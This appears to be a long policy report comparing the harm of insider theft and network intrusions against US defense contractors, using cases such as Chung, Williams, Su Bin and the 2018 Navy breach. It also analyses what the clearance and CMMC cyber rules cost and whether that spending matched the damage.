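In publicly known cases, hackers have copied more data from defense contractors than dishonest employees have. The damage done by each group is much harder to compare, because the government keeps most of its damage assessments secret and the ranking can change depending on what counts as damage.

### What counts as damage

Suppose both thefts at Calder Forge happened. The engineer sells the blade drawing and spends a few evenings explaining to the foreign engine maker's designers why the cooling channels bend where they do. The intruder copies the whole engineering server. The figures in the table are invented.

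| Measure | Engineer | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Volume copied | 1 file | 400,000 files |
| Cost of the research | $30 million | $90 million |
| Time the rival saves | 3 years | 1 year |
| Cost of redesign | None | $4 million |
| Risk to missions | Low | High |

Volume is the easiest of these to measure because computer logs record it, but it is the least informative, since most of the 400,000 files could be old purchase orders.

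Companies like to measure a loss by what they spent on research to develop the material, because they have the receipts, but this tends to overstate the loss. Calder Forge still has its drawing and can still make blades, but it has lost the advantage of being the only company that can.

Time saved is closer than research cost to what a rival wants from a theft. If the foreign company would have needed eight years to develop the blade alone but needs only five with the engineer's help, he has saved it three years. If its own designers were about to solve the problem, he has saved it almost nothing, even though the research cost $30 million.

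The redesign cost is the amount the victim pays to make the stolen information useless. Here the server also held settings for the engine's electronic controls, which the manufacturer can change for $4 million. The foreign company would still know how the cooling works after any redesign.

Risk to lives and missions may have little to do with the other measures. A list of the conditions in which a fighter jet's engine stalls costs almost nothing to compile, but it could help an enemy pilot shoot the jet down.

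Which kind of theft is worse depends on the measure. The engineer did more harm if the goal is to stay years ahead of the foreign company, and the intruder did more by the other measures.

### Four thefts compared

Four cases have enough public detail to compare. Two involved insiders. Dongfan Chung was an engineer at Boeing, and Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, the division of the contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments. The other two cases were intrusions. In one, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, helped hackers in China steal data on Boeing's C-17 military cargo plane. In the other, hackers took submarine warfare data from a Navy contractor in 2018.

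| | Chung | Williams | C-17 data | Navy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Employee, later a contractor at the same company | Executive | Hackers guided by an outside expert | Hackers |
| Material | Over 300,000 pages found at his home | At least eight components of hacking software | About 630,000 files, by the hackers' count | 614 gigabytes |
| Period | About 1979 to 2006 | April 2022 to August 2025 | 2008 to 2014 | Early 2018 |
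| Official figure for the harm | None | $35 million | None | None |
| Prison sentence | 188 months | 87 months | 46 months, for Su | None |

Federal agents searched Chung's house in September 2006. About 250,000 of the pages were in binders in an unfinished storage area under the house, according to the appeals court opinion in Justia's *USA v. Dongfan Chung* (2011). The papers covered the space shuttle, the Delta IV rocket, the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter.

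The page count is a poor guide to the damage because it covers what Chung had at home. He may have sent China much less, or other documents he kept no copies of. Prosecutors alleged that only six documents contained trade secrets, about a shuttle antenna and the Delta IV (case summary in Quimbee's *U.S. v. Chung*). But prosecutors choose the documents they can most easily prove are secret, so the six don't measure the value of the rest. The trial judge said at sentencing that he could not put a price on the harm (US Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2012)).

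Williams took very little by volume. He sold parts of exploits, programs that use a flaw in a phone or computer to break into it. His employer was supposed to sell them only to the US government and select allies, but he sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million and received $1.3 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted causing his employer an estimated $35 million in losses (Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026)), about 27 times what he was paid.

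That gap is unsurprising. An exploit works only until the manufacturer learns of the flaw and fixes it. If the broker's customers use one carelessly and somebody notices, the American agencies that paid for it can no longer use it either.

The $35 million is a loss to the company and excludes any damage the buyers did with the software. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said the tools would have let Russia into "millions of digital devices", but her office's announcement did not identify any device that Russia had broken into with them.

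The Justice Department called Williams's employer a cleared contractor (Insurance Journal, 2025), so the company had to have an insider threat program for the whole period. Williams still stole from its secure network for more than three years, and he kept dealing with the broker after the FBI interviewed him about the thefts.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, keeps a list of Chinese espionage cases. Its entry on Su says only that he worked with people in China to get into Boeing's networks. According to the FBI's 2014 complaint, Su, who ran an aviation business and lived in Canada, told two hackers whom to target and marked the files worth copying on lists of what they could reach. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

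The figure of 630,000 files comes from the hackers' own report on the operation. They also claimed to have spent about $400,000 to get data on an aircraft that had cost $3.4 billion to develop. Both claims deserve some suspicion because the hackers had good reason to make the operation look like a bargain.

Separate tallies of what insiders and intruders took may also count some C-17 data twice. Chung's indictment alleged that he took trade secrets about the C-17 too, according to the US Department of Justice. If he and the hackers both delivered C-17 data to China, some of it may have been the same, and the second copy would have been worth less. China's own large cargo plane, the Y-20, looks much like the C-17, but that resemblance doesn't show how many years either theft saved Chinese engineers, who were already developing the Y-20 when Su's group began work.

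The Navy theft was the largest of the four in bytes. According to CSIS, the hackers took material on a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, information from submarine radio rooms related to cryptographic systems, and a Navy unit's electronic warfare library. The Washington Post, which broke the story in June 2018, reported that the contractor had kept all this on an unclassified network, though officials thought the files might count as classified when combined. The theft happened within weeks of the December 2017 deadline for contractors to meet NIST SP 800-171. The Navy has never published an assessment of the harm.

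CSIS also lists intrusions into the F-35 fighter program in 2007 and 2012, the second of which reached classified information.

If a scanned page takes up 100 kilobytes, Chung's papers come to 30 gigabytes, about a twentieth of the Navy theft. Ranking the thefts by prison sentence almost exactly reverses their order by size. Chung received the longest sentence, and nobody has gone to prison for the Navy theft. A prison sentence depends on whether a court can reach the thief, so it measures damage no better than a page count does.

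### What the published counts leave out

CSIS counted 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage directed at the United States since 2000. Hackers were involved in 46 percent of them. The other 54 percent mix insider theft with other cases, such as scientists who hid their Chinese funding and agents who harassed people wanted by Beijing. Only 29 percent of all 224 cases were attempts to get military technology.

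The entries also vary enormously in size, though each counts as one case. One is about an employee who took trade secrets from Orbit Irrigation, a sprinkler company. Another is about the 2021 attack on Microsoft's email software, which hit more than 30,000 organizations. A third covers the Defense Science Board's finding that hackers had stolen designs for at least seven major weapons, including the Patriot and THAAD missile defenses and the Black Hawk helicopter.

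The list also has errors. CSIS lists the same theft of space shuttle data twice, in identical words, under April 2005 and April 2006. It attributes a theft of General Electric's turbine secrets in April 2019 to hackers, although the main defendant in the case prosecutors announced that month was a GE engineer. A few such mistakes would be enough to change which group has the majority.

CSIS calls its list "more anecdotal than we would like". The list leaves out spying by countries other than China, so it would not include Williams. It also leaves out most smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property. Trade secret suits often involve former employees, so including the lawsuits might well raise the insider share.

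DCSA counts attempts, sorting cleared contractors' reports of suspicious contacts each year by the method the foreigner used. DCSA (2026), released in January, reported that sending in a résumé was the most common method and described a significant shift from purely technical attacks toward tactics aimed at people.

This is useful for deciding what to warn recruiters about, but it is a poor measure of losses, because rejected applicants take nothing, however many there are, and a single intruder can take everything on a server. Most people who send a résumé want a job. Even an applicant backed by an intelligence service is still an outsider trying to become an insider, and the company may reject the application.

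The counting method also overrepresents résumés relative to intrusions, because every résumé has a name on it, while a skilled intruder does nothing that anyone would report. DCSA may also miss intrusions that contractors report only to DC3, and uncleared suppliers don't have to report contacts to DCSA.

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a DoD research office, studies spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who began spying, or tried to, in those years. Herbig used newspapers, books and other open sources, and included some people who were never convicted, such as those who defected or died first.

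| When they began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Passed information | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Worked for a government contractor | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Had no clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |

Contractors' share nearly doubled in the last period. Herbig thinks this is probably because the government hired many more of them after September 11, 2001, so the increase is not evidence that contractors' employees became less loyal. The growth in spies without clearances is more interesting because the NISPOM's insider threat program is mostly about people who have them. About a third of all the spies without clearances worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets, but a quarter passed information that was not classified.

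Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers "heartening". I would be more cautious because of how the periods end. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and a very good spy who began in 1995 might still be spying. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer at several US agencies, became a Cuban agent in 1983, and the public learned of it only in 2013.

The study can't settle the ranking because it covers only American citizens. That excludes hackers in China, and it would exclude Williams, who is Australian. The study also doesn't estimate how much each spy harmed the country, though it has data on their jobs, motives, methods and punishments.

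### How the big dollar estimates were made

The best-known dollar figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. In 2013 it put the annual loss at more than $300 billion, roughly the value of US exports to Asia. In 2017 it gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion, an estimate that is easier to break down into its parts.

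| Part of the 2017 estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $29 billion |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Trade secret theft | $180 billion | $540 billion |
| Total before rounding | $227 billion | $587 billion |

Trade secrets make up 79 percent of the low figure and 92 percent of the high one. Fake handbags and copied software, which have nothing to do with defense secrets, are a small part of the total. The total therefore depends mostly on how the commission arrived at the trade secret figures.

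It calculated 1 percent and 3 percent of US gross domestic product, which was about $18 trillion in 2015, instead of adding up thefts. The percentages came from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade, which also had no reliable data on stolen trade secrets. The two organizations looked at estimates for other illicit activities, such as corruption and drug trafficking, and reasoned that trade secret theft was probably similar in size relative to the economy.

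The published total is a guess about one hidden activity based on guesses about others. It could be right, but the calculation doesn't distinguish theft by employees from theft by hackers, or defense firms from other victims, so the total can't be divided between insiders and intruders.

The $180 billion figure also implies a very large number of unreported thefts. Among the larger thefts on CSIS's list is one of can-coating secrets worth more than $100 million. Thieves would have to steal $100 million worth of secrets 1,800 times a year, or about five times a day, to reach $180 billion. CSIS says only that the long-term cost cannot be measured precisely and that estimates "run into the billions of dollars".

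The $35 million in the Williams case is far smaller and far more trustworthy, since it covers one man's thefts from one company and he admitted it. Few such figures exist for intrusions. Adding up the valuations in criminal cases would mostly measure insider theft, because the people arrested are mostly insiders.

### Why the public record is lopsided

Prosecutors can reach an employee in California much more easily than an officer in Shanghai. In 2014 the Justice Department charged members of a Chinese military hacking unit with breaking into six American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Prosecutors could reach Su because he was living in Canada. According to CSIS, Yanjun Xu, convicted in 2021, was the first Chinese intelligence officer the United States extradited and tried, and he mainly recruited aviation experts.

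The public record of insider cases therefore includes exhibits, witness testimony and valuations, while many intrusions are publicly known only from a single news story. Someone who relied only on court records would conclude that employees committed nearly all defense theft.

The record also depends on who gets caught, and it isn't obvious whether insiders or intruders are better at hiding. Chung spied for more than 25 years. Investigators found him while investigating another engineer, Chi Mak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer gets 15 years in spying for China*. Without that investigation, they might never have found the binders under Chung's house.

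Hackers tend to reuse their tools and computers, so one discovery can expose many thefts. In February 2013, security researchers linked one Chinese military unit to break-ins at 115 American victims since 2006. A dishonest employee seldom leaves evidence that would identify others elsewhere. But an intruder whose tools nobody has seen before may also leave no evidence that anyone recognizes.

Only a large difference in detection rates could reverse the ranking of insiders and intruders. Suppose the public record contains 100 insider thefts and 100 intrusions. If investigators find half of all intrusions and a tenth of all insider thefts, there were 200 intrusions and 1,000 insider thefts. Swapping the two rates would give 1,000 intrusions and 200 insider thefts. Nobody knows the true rates, and counting more known cases will not reveal them.

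Politics also affects what the government announces. CSIS suggests that the rise in cases after 2009 may partly reflect officials' greater willingness to name China. That would increase the published number of intrusions even if hacking had not increased, because officials usually choose whether to attribute an intrusion to a foreign government, whereas arrests tend to become public anyway.

DoD has better information than the public, but it doesn't publish its program offices' damage assessments. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the best evidence that a rival has used a stolen design usually comes from spying on the rival, and publishing the assessment could expose the source.

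Even DoD may not know what became of the files. A foreign intelligence service can copy a million documents but lack the engineers to make sense of them, and files it never reads save it no time, however many it took. This is why the hackers who got into Boeing's network needed Su, who understood aircraft and could tell them what to take.

### Do stolen files work without the people?

Stolen files alone may be worth much less than their owners fear. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that modern weapons are now too complex for a country to simply copy from stolen plans. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and lies in the habits of experienced engineers and the organizations they work for. The paper cites China's long difficulty in making engines for its stealth fighter, despite years of stealing American aviation data.

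Jet engines are a good example. A drawing of a turbine blade gives its shape and material, but it may not show how quickly to cool the metal or which of the small cracks that appear in every batch are harmless. A rival with only the drawing might spend years making faulty blades before it worked these things out.

If this is right, the most damaging thief could be someone who copies nothing. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, made six trips to China between 2003 and 2005 to help it design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. CSIS reports that China paid him at least $110,000. Herbig found ten spies without current clearances who relied on their memory of classified information. They didn't need to copy a file when they sold that information, so user activity monitoring would have had no copying to record.

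Williams's contracts also fit the argument. The Russian broker agreed to pay once for the software and then periodically for follow-on support. It evidently thought that help from someone who understood the exploits was worth paying for even after it had them.

His case also shows that the argument is weakest for software, which is much closer to a finished product than a drawing is. An exploit can break into a phone as soon as it arrives, whether or not the buyer could have written it, and support only keeps it working for longer. Some information is also useful as soon as it is known, such as the frequency a radar uses or the range of a missile. Much of the Navy material was probably of this kind, since an enemy can benefit from learning how to find an American submarine without being able to build one.

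A foreign company can also acquire know-how legally, for example by hiring a retired engineer to explain drawings that hackers stole for it. The company needs both the intrusion and the engineer's advice, so the damage can't sensibly be divided between them. This may be why the résumés and job offers in DCSA's latest report matter more than the modest number of documents they yielded would suggest.

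### What can be ranked

Intruders took more data from contractors than insiders did. Manning and Snowden were insiders who also took huge numbers of files, but from government systems. Gong's 3,600 files from HRL are closer to what an employee typically takes from a contractor. One group of intruders can also steal from many companies by using the same tools against one supplier after another, while an employee usually steals from one employer.

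Insiders have an advantage over intruders with classified systems that are cut off from other networks, because they already have physical access. When the secret is how to manufacture something, each file an insider takes probably also saves a rival more time than a file an intruder takes. This second claim is less certain because it rests on a plausible theory and a few cases like Gowadia's.

The public evidence does not show whether insiders or intruders did more total damage. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, calls insiders "the most damaging vector" of Chinese economic espionage. He may be right, particularly if damage is measured by the years of development the theft saved. But CSIS counts incidents, DCSA counts attempts and PERSEREC counts people, so none of their figures can confirm his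 claim, and the intellectual property commission's total cannot be divided between insiders and intruders.

DoD could compare thefts by insiders and intruders better without revealing its sources. It could score each confirmed theft on the same few measures, such as years of development saved for the recipient and cost of redesign, and publish only the totals for each group. The totals would omit undetected thefts, but they would measure the same kinds of harm for both groups.

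## What did each set of rules cost, and did spending follow the damage?

Official estimates put the cost of protecting government secrets at contractors in the billions of dollars a year, but they don't separate spending on watching insiders from spending on stopping intruders. Contractors that store classified material spent up to $1.49 billion protecting it in 2017, including an unknown amount on insider threat programs. DoD expected CMMC to cost contractors about $4 billion a year, not counting most of the security measures themselves. These figures are too rough to show whether effort followed the damage. The history of the rules suggests that DoD mostly responded to scandals, through whichever office had the power to act.

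### The costs side by side

| Rules | Cost | Who pays first | One-time | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Protecting classified information, all agencies, fiscal 2017 | Government | Not separated | $18.39 billion |
| Clearance | Protecting it at contractor sites that store it, 2017 | Contractors | Not separated | Up to $1.49 billion |
| Clearance | Insider threat programs alone | Contractors | Not separated | Not separated |
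| Clearance | Changes in the 2020 NISPOM rule | Contractors | $55 million to review contracts | $10.5 million on average, including the one-time cost |
| Clearance | The same changes | Government | Included in the average | $0.8 million on average |
| Clearance | DCSA's industrial security work, fiscal 2025 | Government | Not separated | $163 million |
| Cyber | CMMC, if fully rolled out | Contractors | Included in the average | About $4 billion on average |
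| Cyber | CMMC, if fully rolled out | Government | Included in the average | About $10 million on average |
| Cyber | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors | Left out of the CMMC estimate | Left out of the CMMC estimate |
| Cyber | Full budgets of the CMMC office, DIBCAC and DC3 | Government | Not counted | Not counted |

The first two figures come from the *2017 Report to the President*, an annual report by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). The CMMC figures come from DoD's October 2024 program rule. The amounts are in the dollars of different years, and the last row means the table understates government spending on the cyber rules.

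The $18.39 billion paid for guards, safes, background checks and encryption across the whole government, and most of it would have been spent even without insider threat programs. More than a third went to protecting classified computer systems.

The $4 billion is also a forecast. Contractors have probably spent much less so far, because DoD suspended CMMC's second phase before most companies needed a certificate.

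The column shows who pays first, but others may end up bearing some of the cost. A contractor may be able to charge some of its security costs to its government contracts, in which case taxpayers cover part of the contractors' share. A small subcontractor with a fixed-price order is less likely to recover the money.

### Looking for the insider threat programs

ISOO's *2016 Annual Report* divides the government's costs into nine categories, none of which is insider threat. An agency could put its insider threat program's monitoring software under computer systems, the senior official's salary under security management and the yearly briefing under training. The report doesn't divide contractors' costs into categories, because companies keep their accounts differently from the government.

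Contractors' estimated security costs rose by about $216 million, from $1.27 billion in fiscal 2016 to $1.49 billion in fiscal 2017. Insider threat programs may have contributed, because Change 2 required contractors to have insider threat plans by November 30, 2016, early in fiscal 2017. If the programs caused the whole increase, they cost an average of about $59,000 for each of the 3,658 sites that stored classified material.

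That is probably far too high for the first year, because contractors had done little of the expensive work by then. ISOO says that in the first phase the Defense Security Service required them to name a program manager and train their employees. An hour of training for all 543,462 contractor employees with Secret clearances would cost about $38 million at the labor rate DoD used in its 2020 rule. Training for Top Secret holders and part of a manager's time at each site would add to this, but they would have to cost several times $38 million to explain the whole increase.

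The survey was also imprecise. It drew on 1,038 sites, and the published total adds a $73 million margin for sampling error to DoD's best estimate of $1.41 billion. ISOO halted the survey after 2017 to wait for a better method, so it doesn't show whether costs kept rising as companies installed monitoring tools.

More than 8,000 cleared sites that store nothing classified were outside the survey altogether. They have to run insider threat programs too.

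The cost estimate for the 2020 rule that turned the NISPOM into a regulation leaves out insider threat programs, because the Department of Defense (DoD) priced only what the rule changed and contractors already had to run those programs. The largest continuing cost in the estimate is $16.8 million a year for foreign travel reports by employees with Secret clearances. DoD used a travel database in which each person who appeared had made about 0.9 trips in 2019, and applied that average to every Secret-cleared contractor employee. This treats people who never leave the country as if they traveled almost every year, so the estimate is probably too high.

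DoD then subtracted $11.8 million a year in savings from ending an approval delay that affected 20 companies with owners in allied countries. It assumed that each of their employees on certain contracts would save 320 hours a year, or eight working weeks. The $10.5 million average therefore depends heavily on two doubtful assumptions, neither of which concerns insider threat programs.

DoD's budget documents are only slightly more helpful. DCSA lists insider threat separately from industrial security in its research budget, and the fiscal 2026 request for the insider threat line was zero. HigherGov's *Countering Threats Automated Platform*, an entry in a commercial budget database, shows a $5 million request for DCSA software that helps find insider threats. Research budgets exclude analysts' salaries, so a zero request doesn't mean DoD stopped working on the problem.

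DCSA's spending on all its industrial security work rose 59 percent, from $102.8 million in fiscal 2023 to $163.2 million in fiscal 2025, according to k4i's *DCSA Industrial Security Spending Surged to $163 Million in FY2025*, a blog post that summarizes GAO's figures. The number of security reviews DCSA completed rose 28 percent over the same period. Of the 76 positions it added in the last year, 42 were at headquarters, partly to vet more companies, so not all of the extra money went to inspections. Insider threat programs are also only one of the things inspectors look at.

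### What the CMMC estimate leaves out

For a small company, DoD's program rule puts the cost of a Level 2 certificate at $104,670 over three years.

| Step | Estimated cost to a small company |
|---|---|
| Planning and preparation | $20,699 |
| The assessment | $76,743 |
| Reporting the results | $2,851 |
| Three yearly affirmations | $4,377 |
| Total | $104,670 |

DoD assumed that about $31,000 of this would go to the C3PAO. Most of the rest pays for the company's staff time and for outside help with the assessment. The whole sum pays for proving that the company meets the 110 requirements, not for meeting them.

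At Calder Forge, for example, the $104,670 covers the days the IT manager spends answering the assessors' questions. It excludes the login keys for 200 employees, the new file-sharing software and the months he spent installing it.

DoD reasoned that CMMC didn't cause the expense, because contractors had already promised to meet the requirements under the 7012 clause. This is a normal way to estimate the cost of a new rule.

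DoD assumed in its cost estimate that companies had kept that promise, but it wanted certification because it doubted that they had. For a company that was far behind, certification could cost several times the official estimate.

The same rule shows how much the controls themselves can cost. Because the extra requirements at Level 3 were new, DoD did count the cost of meeting them. It estimated that a small company would spend $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year afterwards, and a larger one $21.1 million and then $4.1 million a year. The 110 basic requirements should be much cheaper, since the Level 3 ones are demanding defenses against skilled attackers. Still, putting in controls can cost far more than having someone check them.

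The proposal to extend CUI rules to civilian contracts is a better guide to the cost of the basic requirements. PolicyRisk's *Federal Acquisition Regulation*, which summarizes the proposal, gives the government's estimate for a small business that must meet Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171. Labor would cost about $148,200 at first and $98,800 a year after that, plus hardware and software.

DoD expected about 82,000 companies to handle CUI at Levels 2 and 3. If each spent the small-business figure of $98,800 a year on labor, the total would be $8.1 billion, twice the published estimate for CMMC. This total is only a rough guide to scale, because large companies would spend more, some small ones would spend less, and many would pay for some of this security anyway to protect their own business.

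### What small companies pay

MeriTalk reported from the November 2026 House hearing that Lyndon Lattie's five-person firm was quoted just under $200,000, nearly double DoD's estimate of $104,670. The quote includes fixing whatever would have stopped the firm from passing, which DoD's estimate leaves out. The shortage of assessors may also have raised the price.

Lattie's figure is weak evidence of what small firms pay in general, because it is a single quote that may differ from the final bill, and he was asking Congress for relief. His case does show clearly that the cost per employee is much higher at small firms. At DoD's own price, a certificate comes to about $21,000 per employee at a five-person firm and $523 per employee at Calder Forge. DoD's estimate for a larger company is $117,768, only an eighth more than for a small one. Every firm has to write a security plan and gather evidence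 for the same 110 requirements, however few people it employs.

The most detailed complaints are in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), which reproduces anonymous comments from the association's members. One company said that keeping up with the requirements can take much of a full-time employee's time, or more than one employee, not counting payments to consultants. It said it had to record a single safeguard in its security plan, policies, configuration records and several other places, so when a software supplier renames a setting, somebody has to find and correct every copy.

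Another member, a small manufacturer, said companies move to expensive government versions of cloud services because they fear an assessor will reject the ordinary ones. A healthcare company pointed out that makers of medical devices generally don't support government-validated encryption, and that altering the software could void a device's warranty or regulatory approval. These companies want cheaper rules and may exaggerate, but their complaints are specific, and DoD could check most of them by asking for invoices and assessment records.

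The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy represents small firms within the government. In a July 2026 notice, it passed on DoD's request for evidence about costs but did not estimate them itself (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026).

In 2017, small contractors that stored classified material spent an average of $133,612 a year protecting it. A small company with CUI would pay about $133,700 a year if it spent $98,800 a year on labor and spread the cost of a $104,670 certificate over three years. The close match is a coincidence, and the classified figure would be higher after adjusting for inflation. Still, protecting CUI properly appears to cost a small firm about as much as protecting classified material, even though the government considers CUI less sensitive.

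### Effort besides money

| Measure | Clearance rules | Cyber rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 10,000, with 12,500 facilities | About 221,000 expected under CMMC, 78,000 of them needing an outside assessment |
| Inspectors | 479 DCSA staff, 329 of them in the field | 633 certified private assessors, plus DoD's own |
| Time from policy to binding rule | November 2012 to May 2016 | January 2020 to November 2025 |
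| Checks or penalties | 4,634 security reviews in fiscal 2025 | 17 False Claims Act settlements since 2021 |

DCSA has one field employee for every 38 cleared facilities, while CMMC would have had one certified assessor for every 121 companies that needed a Level 2 certificate. Neither workforce was large enough to meet DoD's schedule, but each cleared company got more attention, and got it from government employees.

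DoD needs money from Congress to hire staff before it can inspect more cleared companies. But under CMMC, companies pay for their own assessments, which is why DoD expected the program to cost the government only about $10 million a year. DoD could therefore require tens of thousands of assessments without having to fund them.

The length of each rulemaking is weaker evidence of DoD's priorities than it appears, because the two efforts needed different legal steps. DoD could extend insider threat programs to contractors by amending a manual, while CMMC needed two regulations and went through a redesign. Regulations on insider threats could be slow too. The directive on how agencies run the industrial security program gained insider threat provisions in May 2018, 16 months after ISOO proposed them, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program*.

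The last row compares activities that have no common scale. A security review usually ends with a rating and perhaps some problems to fix, while a False Claims Act case can cost a company millions of dollars. One settlement may also scare hundreds of other companies into closing their security gaps, an effect that a count of cases doesn't measure.

### Why spending should not simply match losses

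To divide a budget well, DoD needs to know how much loss the next dollar would prevent. Total losses only show how much is at stake, so even if intruders cause most of the damage, it doesn't necessarily follow that stopping them should get most of the money.

Suppose, using invented figures, that insiders cost contractors $40 million a year, intruders cost them $100 million, and DoD has $20 million a year to spend on prevention. The first $10 million spent on either problem pays for the easiest improvements, so it does more good than the next $10 million spent on the same problem.

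| Spending | Loss prevented if spent on insiders | Loss prevented if spent on intruders |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $12 million | $8 million |
| Second $10 million | $3 million | $6 million |

Insiders cause $40 of every $140 lost, so a proportional split spends $5.7 million on stopping insiders and $14.3 million on stopping intruders. The estimates below assume that prevented losses rise evenly with spending within each step. The $5.7 million pays for 57 percent of the first step against insiders and prevents $6.9 million in losses. The $14.3 million pays for all of the first step against intruders, which prevents $8 million, and 43 percent of the second, which prevents another $2.6 million.

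| How DoD divides $20 million | Insiders | Intruders | Total loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on intruders | $0 | $20 million | $14 million |
| Everything on insiders | $20 million | $0 | $15 million |
| In proportion to losses | $5.7 million | $14.3 million | $17.4 million |
| Evenly | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The even split is best only because it funds the two most useful steps, worth $12 million and $8 million. If DoD had another $10 million, it should spend all of it on stopping intruders, because the next step there would prevent $6 million in losses, compared with $3 million for the next step against insiders.

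The example also assumes DoD has to spend the full $20 million, so a rule can be the best available use of the budget and still cost more than it saves. If DoD could keep whatever it didn't use, it should stop after spending the first $10 million on insiders, since the next step costs $10 million and prevents only $8 million in losses.

Spending in proportion to losses is best in some cases. Suppose that every time DoD doubles its spending on a threat, it prevents a further 5 percent of the original losses from that threat, and the percentage is the same for insiders and intruders. The benefit of the next dollar is then proportional to the threat's losses divided by what DoD already spends on it. DoD gets the most from its budget when that ratio is equal for both threats, which means spending in proportion to losses. But there is no particular reason to expect the same diminishing returns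 from warning supervisors about a troubled engineer as from fixing a server.

Known losses can also mislead because they include only what the defenses failed to prevent. If insiders steal little classified material, the threat may always have been small, or clearances and monitoring may be stopping it. In the second case, cutting the budget because losses are low would be a mistake.

The same test applies within the cyber rules. The small manufacturer in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement comments called the outside assessment its largest cost and the one with the least direct return, because the controls are already in place by the time the assessor arrives. It would rather spend the money on training, monitoring and backups. That makes sense for a company that has the controls, but one that only believes it has them, or says so to win a contract, may not install them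 until it faces an assessment. DoD can't easily tell the two kinds of company apart without one.

The test also supports looking at insiders who steal CUI. DoD requires so little monitoring for this kind of theft that the cheapest steps are still available, such as an alert when someone copies thousands of files to a personal drive. Early steps often prevent the most loss per dollar, though nobody has measured whether that is true of these steps.

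### Did effort follow the damage?

Some of the evidence fits the idea that DoD put its effort where it was losing most. Intruders have taken more data from contractors than insiders have, and the cyber rules cover far more companies and are expected to cost more than the insider threat rules. DoD widened the 7012 clause in 2015 after years of large network thefts, and created CMMC two years after hackers took submarine warfare data from a Navy contractor.

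The heavy spending on classified information is also consistent with this. A classified document should do more damage than a CUI drawing if it gets out, so it is reasonable to spend more on protecting it.

The effort came late. Hackers had reached the F-35 program by 2007, but the first version of the clause dates from 2013. Contracts began requiring a passing self-assessment in 2025, 18 years after that intrusion.

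Government agencies had trouble paying for CUI protection as well. ISOO found that they received no dedicated money for their CUI programs in fiscal 2017, the year before contractors were due to meet the NIST standard, so they had to use existing staff and budgets. This was partly because the CUI regulation took effect during that fiscal year and the White House had not yet asked agencies to budget for it. Those programs also covered the agencies' own handling of CUI, and DoD may have paid for work on contractors' networks from other budgets. Still, if spending had followed the damage, agencies would probably have received some money to protect the kind of information hackers were taking.

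### Scandals and separate offices

The insider rules followed public scandals closely. The executive order came a year after Manning's leaks became front-page news, and Change 2 came after Snowden and the Navy Yard shooting. In its 2020 rule, the Department of Defense said that many of the new reporting requirements were "a direct result of recent national security breaches by trusted insiders". The department traced those requirements to a review of clearances that the president ordered after the Navy Yard shooting.

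FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reported that government spending on protecting classified information had also risen, almost doubling since 2009, a period that includes both the Manning and Snowden leaks. The increase also covers new computer systems and more background investigations, so the leaks can't account for all of it.

A scandal is sometimes good evidence of damage, and officials were right not to ignore Manning's. But Congress notices when stolen files appear in a newspaper, while a foreign intelligence service has every reason to keep quiet about the drawings it copied. A government that responds mainly to scandals will therefore put too much of its security spending into stopping leakers rather than spies.

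The division of powers within DoD explains the rules' requirements better than the scandals do. One side had power over clearances and the other over contracts. Each used the power it had, and neither covered the employee without a clearance who steals CUI. A planner dividing a single budget by risk would have been less likely to leave that gap.

MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) supports this explanation. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, interviewed and surveyed contractors and others about the security rules they work under. It attributed most of their problems to fragmented oversight and inconsistent practice, and few to gaps in law or policy. In one example, foreign-owned companies that had passed a CMMC assessment had to prove the same controls again.

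The study describes its evidence as the experience of 6,734 companies. About 98 percent of those were members or clients of 35 associations and service providers that spoke for them, so the evidence came directly from only 105 organizations. That is enough to show that the duplication exists, but not how common it is.

The offices involved acted together to suspend CMMC in 2026, partly because of the price to small companies. No famous theft came before the suspension, so neither scandals nor office boundaries explain it. The cost to suppliers therefore also shaped how much effort DoD made, at least once the companies had organized to complain.

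### What the records can settle

The records are good enough to date each rule, but not to judge whether DoD divided its effort well. That would require knowing what DoD and its contractors spent on each threat, how much they lost to it, and how much loss the spending prevented.

Official spending figures are unreliable even where they exist. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives the totals that agencies reported for clearance investigations.

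| Fiscal year | Reported cost of clearance investigations |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | $714 million |
| 2023 | About $300 million |
| 2024 | $983 million |

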